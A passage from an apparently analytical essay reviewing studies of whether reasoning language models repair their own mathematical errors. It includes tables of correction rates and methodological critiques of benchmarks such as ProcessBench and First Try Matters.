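Some of the steps the benchmark marks as mistakes may not be wrong either. In one printed example, the model makes a real error, writing EC = CD − 2 instead of EC = CD + 2. The other example, about a 2 × 2 grid of squares, has two marked mistakes. One is the claim that each square has two shared and two unshared sides, which is true. The other is an unnecessary abstraction.

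### A correct solution with a false answer

In another test, Liao and colleagues took the written solution from a successful run, changed its answer by 1 or 10, and put it at the start of the trace, followed by "Alternatively". One altered solution correctly finds a length of 100/13 but then gives the sum of the numerator and denominator as 103 instead of 113.

The 7B model answered 94.8% of problems correctly when its trace contained the correct solution and 28.5% when it contained the altered one. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. Problem difficulty can't explain these drops, because the problems were the same in both conditions.

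However, a full solution with a false result is more like the traces that Cui and colleagues altered than an ordinary first step, and the outcome is similar. The 66-point drop is also measured against a trace that already contains the right answer, so it includes the loss of that help. In *First Try Matters*, the same 7B model solved 52% of the 2024 AIME problems and 35% of the 2025 ones unaided, so the false answer probably lowered its accuracy by much less than 66 points compared with solving the problems alone.

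### Models shown their own errors

Tsui took errors that three ordinary models had made and left uncorrected, and presented each error in a user's message to the model that had made it. The errors came from ProcessBench and RewardBench 2, a test for models that grade answers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model then reached the right answer, with the number of errors in brackets.

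| Model | ProcessBench | ProcessBench without its two hardest sources | RewardBench 2, facts | RewardBench 2, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 6.1 (198) | 10.5 (105) | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.4 (172) | 12.5 (64) | 5.3 (76) | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9 (274) | 12.4 (105) | 10.8 (130) | 4.3 (138) |

The blind-spot formula is uninformative for these errors because the model corrected none of them in its own turn, so its accuracy there is zero and the blind spot is always 100%. Tsui instead treats the full-set figures, 4.3–10.8%, as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models could have corrected. Suppose a model corrects 8 of its 100 errors when a user presents them. It evidently had the knowledge to correct those 8, but it may lack the knowledge to correct the other 92, or may have it and have failed to use it a second time. The test can't distinguish these cases, so the true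 share could be much higher than 8%.

Even the lower bound assumes that a right answer shows the model could have caught the error. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, it would succeed about that often by starting again, without noticing the error. Some samples are also very small. For example, the 5.3% for Qwen2.5-7B has a margin of error of 5.1 points.

These rates are much lower than those for planted errors in the same position. When the planted error was in the user's message, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 89.5% of the grade-school problems and 57.6% of the competition problems in Self-Correction Bench. The role label can't explain the difference, because both kinds of error appeared in the user's message. Selection probably explains much of it, since a model's own errors come only from problems it has already failed. The rise after removing the two hardest sources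 fits this explanation.

### Wrong traces that nobody altered

Before planting any errors, Phan and colleagues ran their four reasoning models normally and scored the trace's conclusion and the final answer separately. All figures are percentages, and the "rescued" columns give the share of wrong traces that led to a right answer.

| Model | GSM8K: wrong trace | Wrong trace, right answer | Rescued | MATH-500: wrong trace | Wrong trace, right answer | Rescued |
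|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 17.5 | 1.9 | 11 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 7.3 | 0.5 | 7 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 9 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 5.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 8 |

The 8B model's 1.9% on GSM8K is a share of all runs, but only 17.5% of its traces ended wrong, and it still gave a correct final answer after about 11% of those. Each of the remaining rates is based on only a handful of cases. The 8B model also gave a wrong final answer after a correct trace in 0.7% of its GSM8K runs.

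The same model had silently reached the right answer in 55% of GSM8K runs with planted errors. Phan and colleagues take the contrast to mean that models don't use their critique ability on ordinary traces. But the same contrast would appear if the model solved the problem again while writing the answer, because a second attempt usually works after a planted false sum and usually fails on a problem the model can't solve.

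The 11% leaves out errors that the model repaired within its trace, so it describes only the last chance for repair.

### How often a second look changes the answer

*First Try Matters* examines the part of the trace that follows a model's first answer. The study covered eight reasoning models and five sets of maths problems, with 3,427 runs per model. Another language model marked every line where an answer appeared, and a program checked whether each answer was right. The researchers call the text between one answer and the next a reflection.

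More than 90% of reflections either left the answer unchanged or kept a right answer right. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates how often the models repair errors, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that the models corrected. The reported accuracies give a net version of this share, which subtracts the right answers that the models changed to wrong ones. For example, Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong in 18.8% of runs and its accuracy rose by 3.5 points, so it corrected a net share of about 19%. All figures in the table are percentages.

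| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net rescued, all sets | Net rescued, AIME 2024 | Net rescued, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8 | −3 | 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19 | 2 | 67 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15 | 9 | 33 |
| Magistral Small (Mistral) | 82.0 | 85.0 | 17 | 2 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14 | 4 | 67 |

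The net share was between 7% and 19% across all eight models. It was much higher on MATH-500, the easiest set, than on AIME 2024. This suggests that reasoning models repair many of their own errors on problems they are able to solve.

Some of the MATH-500 repairs may not be real, though. In a manual check, about 6% of the extracted answers were faulty. First answers on MATH-500 were wrong in only 5–16% of runs, so a few right answers misread as wrong could account for much of the apparent repair. AIME answers are easier to read correctly because they are whole numbers.

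A separate experiment provides a partial check. The researchers trained a small model to detect the first answer in Qwen3-8B's trace and stopped the reasoning there. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4% on MATH-500 and from 82.1% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. By the same calculation, continued reasoning had corrected 54% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and 19% on AIME. The difference is smaller than in the table but in the same direction.

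*First Try Matters* also reports that reinforcement learning improved first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points in two models, while the contribution of later reflection grew by at most 0.3 points. The researchers conclude that such training improves the first try, not the ability to repair mistakes. That doesn't quite follow, because a model can make and fix many errors before its first answer, and any such repair counts as a better first try. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of about 7,900 tokens before its first answer and 3,300 after it.

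Some later checks may fail because they repeat the earlier reasoning. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that checks by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ after an initial answer mostly did this and added little that could reveal a mistake.

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied changes of strategy anywhere in a trace. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models with reinforcement learning and collected over a million traces on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o labelled the traces in which the model abandoned one strategy for another, and its labels agreed well with people's. These shifts occurred in about 6.3% of traces, did not become more common with training, and usually went with lower accuracy.

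The lower accuracy doesn't show that changing course did harm. Difficulty is again a confound, because a model is more likely to change course when it is stuck. The models were also weak for reasoning models. Training raised the 1.5B model's MATH-500 accuracy only from 31% to 35%.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also ran the models again with an added sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". This raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points where the model had been most uncertain about its next tokens. Some of that gain could come from a second attempt and not from the sentence, but it at least suggests that the models could have solved some of the problems they got wrong.

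Training a model to review its drafts doesn't seem to make repair common either. *REIN* (2026) describes a system that learned to reflect on a draft answer and to abstain when unsure. The system corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

If stronger models make fewer careless slips, the errors that remain may be harder to repair. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, calls this the Error Depth Hypothesis. Li asked three chat models to recheck their own wrong solutions to grade-school problems. DeepSeek's model, the most accurate of the three, corrected 5 of its 30 errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of 148.

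With only 30 errors for the strongest model, the difference could easily be due to chance. Li also had the models classify their own errors and did not report how often they corrected each type, so we can't conclude from the data that misunderstandings are harder to repair than slips in arithmetic. But a model can correct an error without recognizing it. When asked, Claude 3 Haiku judged only 10% of its wrong solutions to be wrong, but it corrected 29% when told to check them.

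The reasoning models in *First Try Matters* don't show the predicted trend. The two with the least accurate first answers, the 7B and 8B R1-Distill models, also corrected the smallest share of their wrong first answers, about 7%. DeepSeek-R1 had the most accurate first answers and corrected 14% of its wrong ones. All the models worked on the same problems, but each had a different set of errors to repair, and a stronger model's errors may still be harder to repair.
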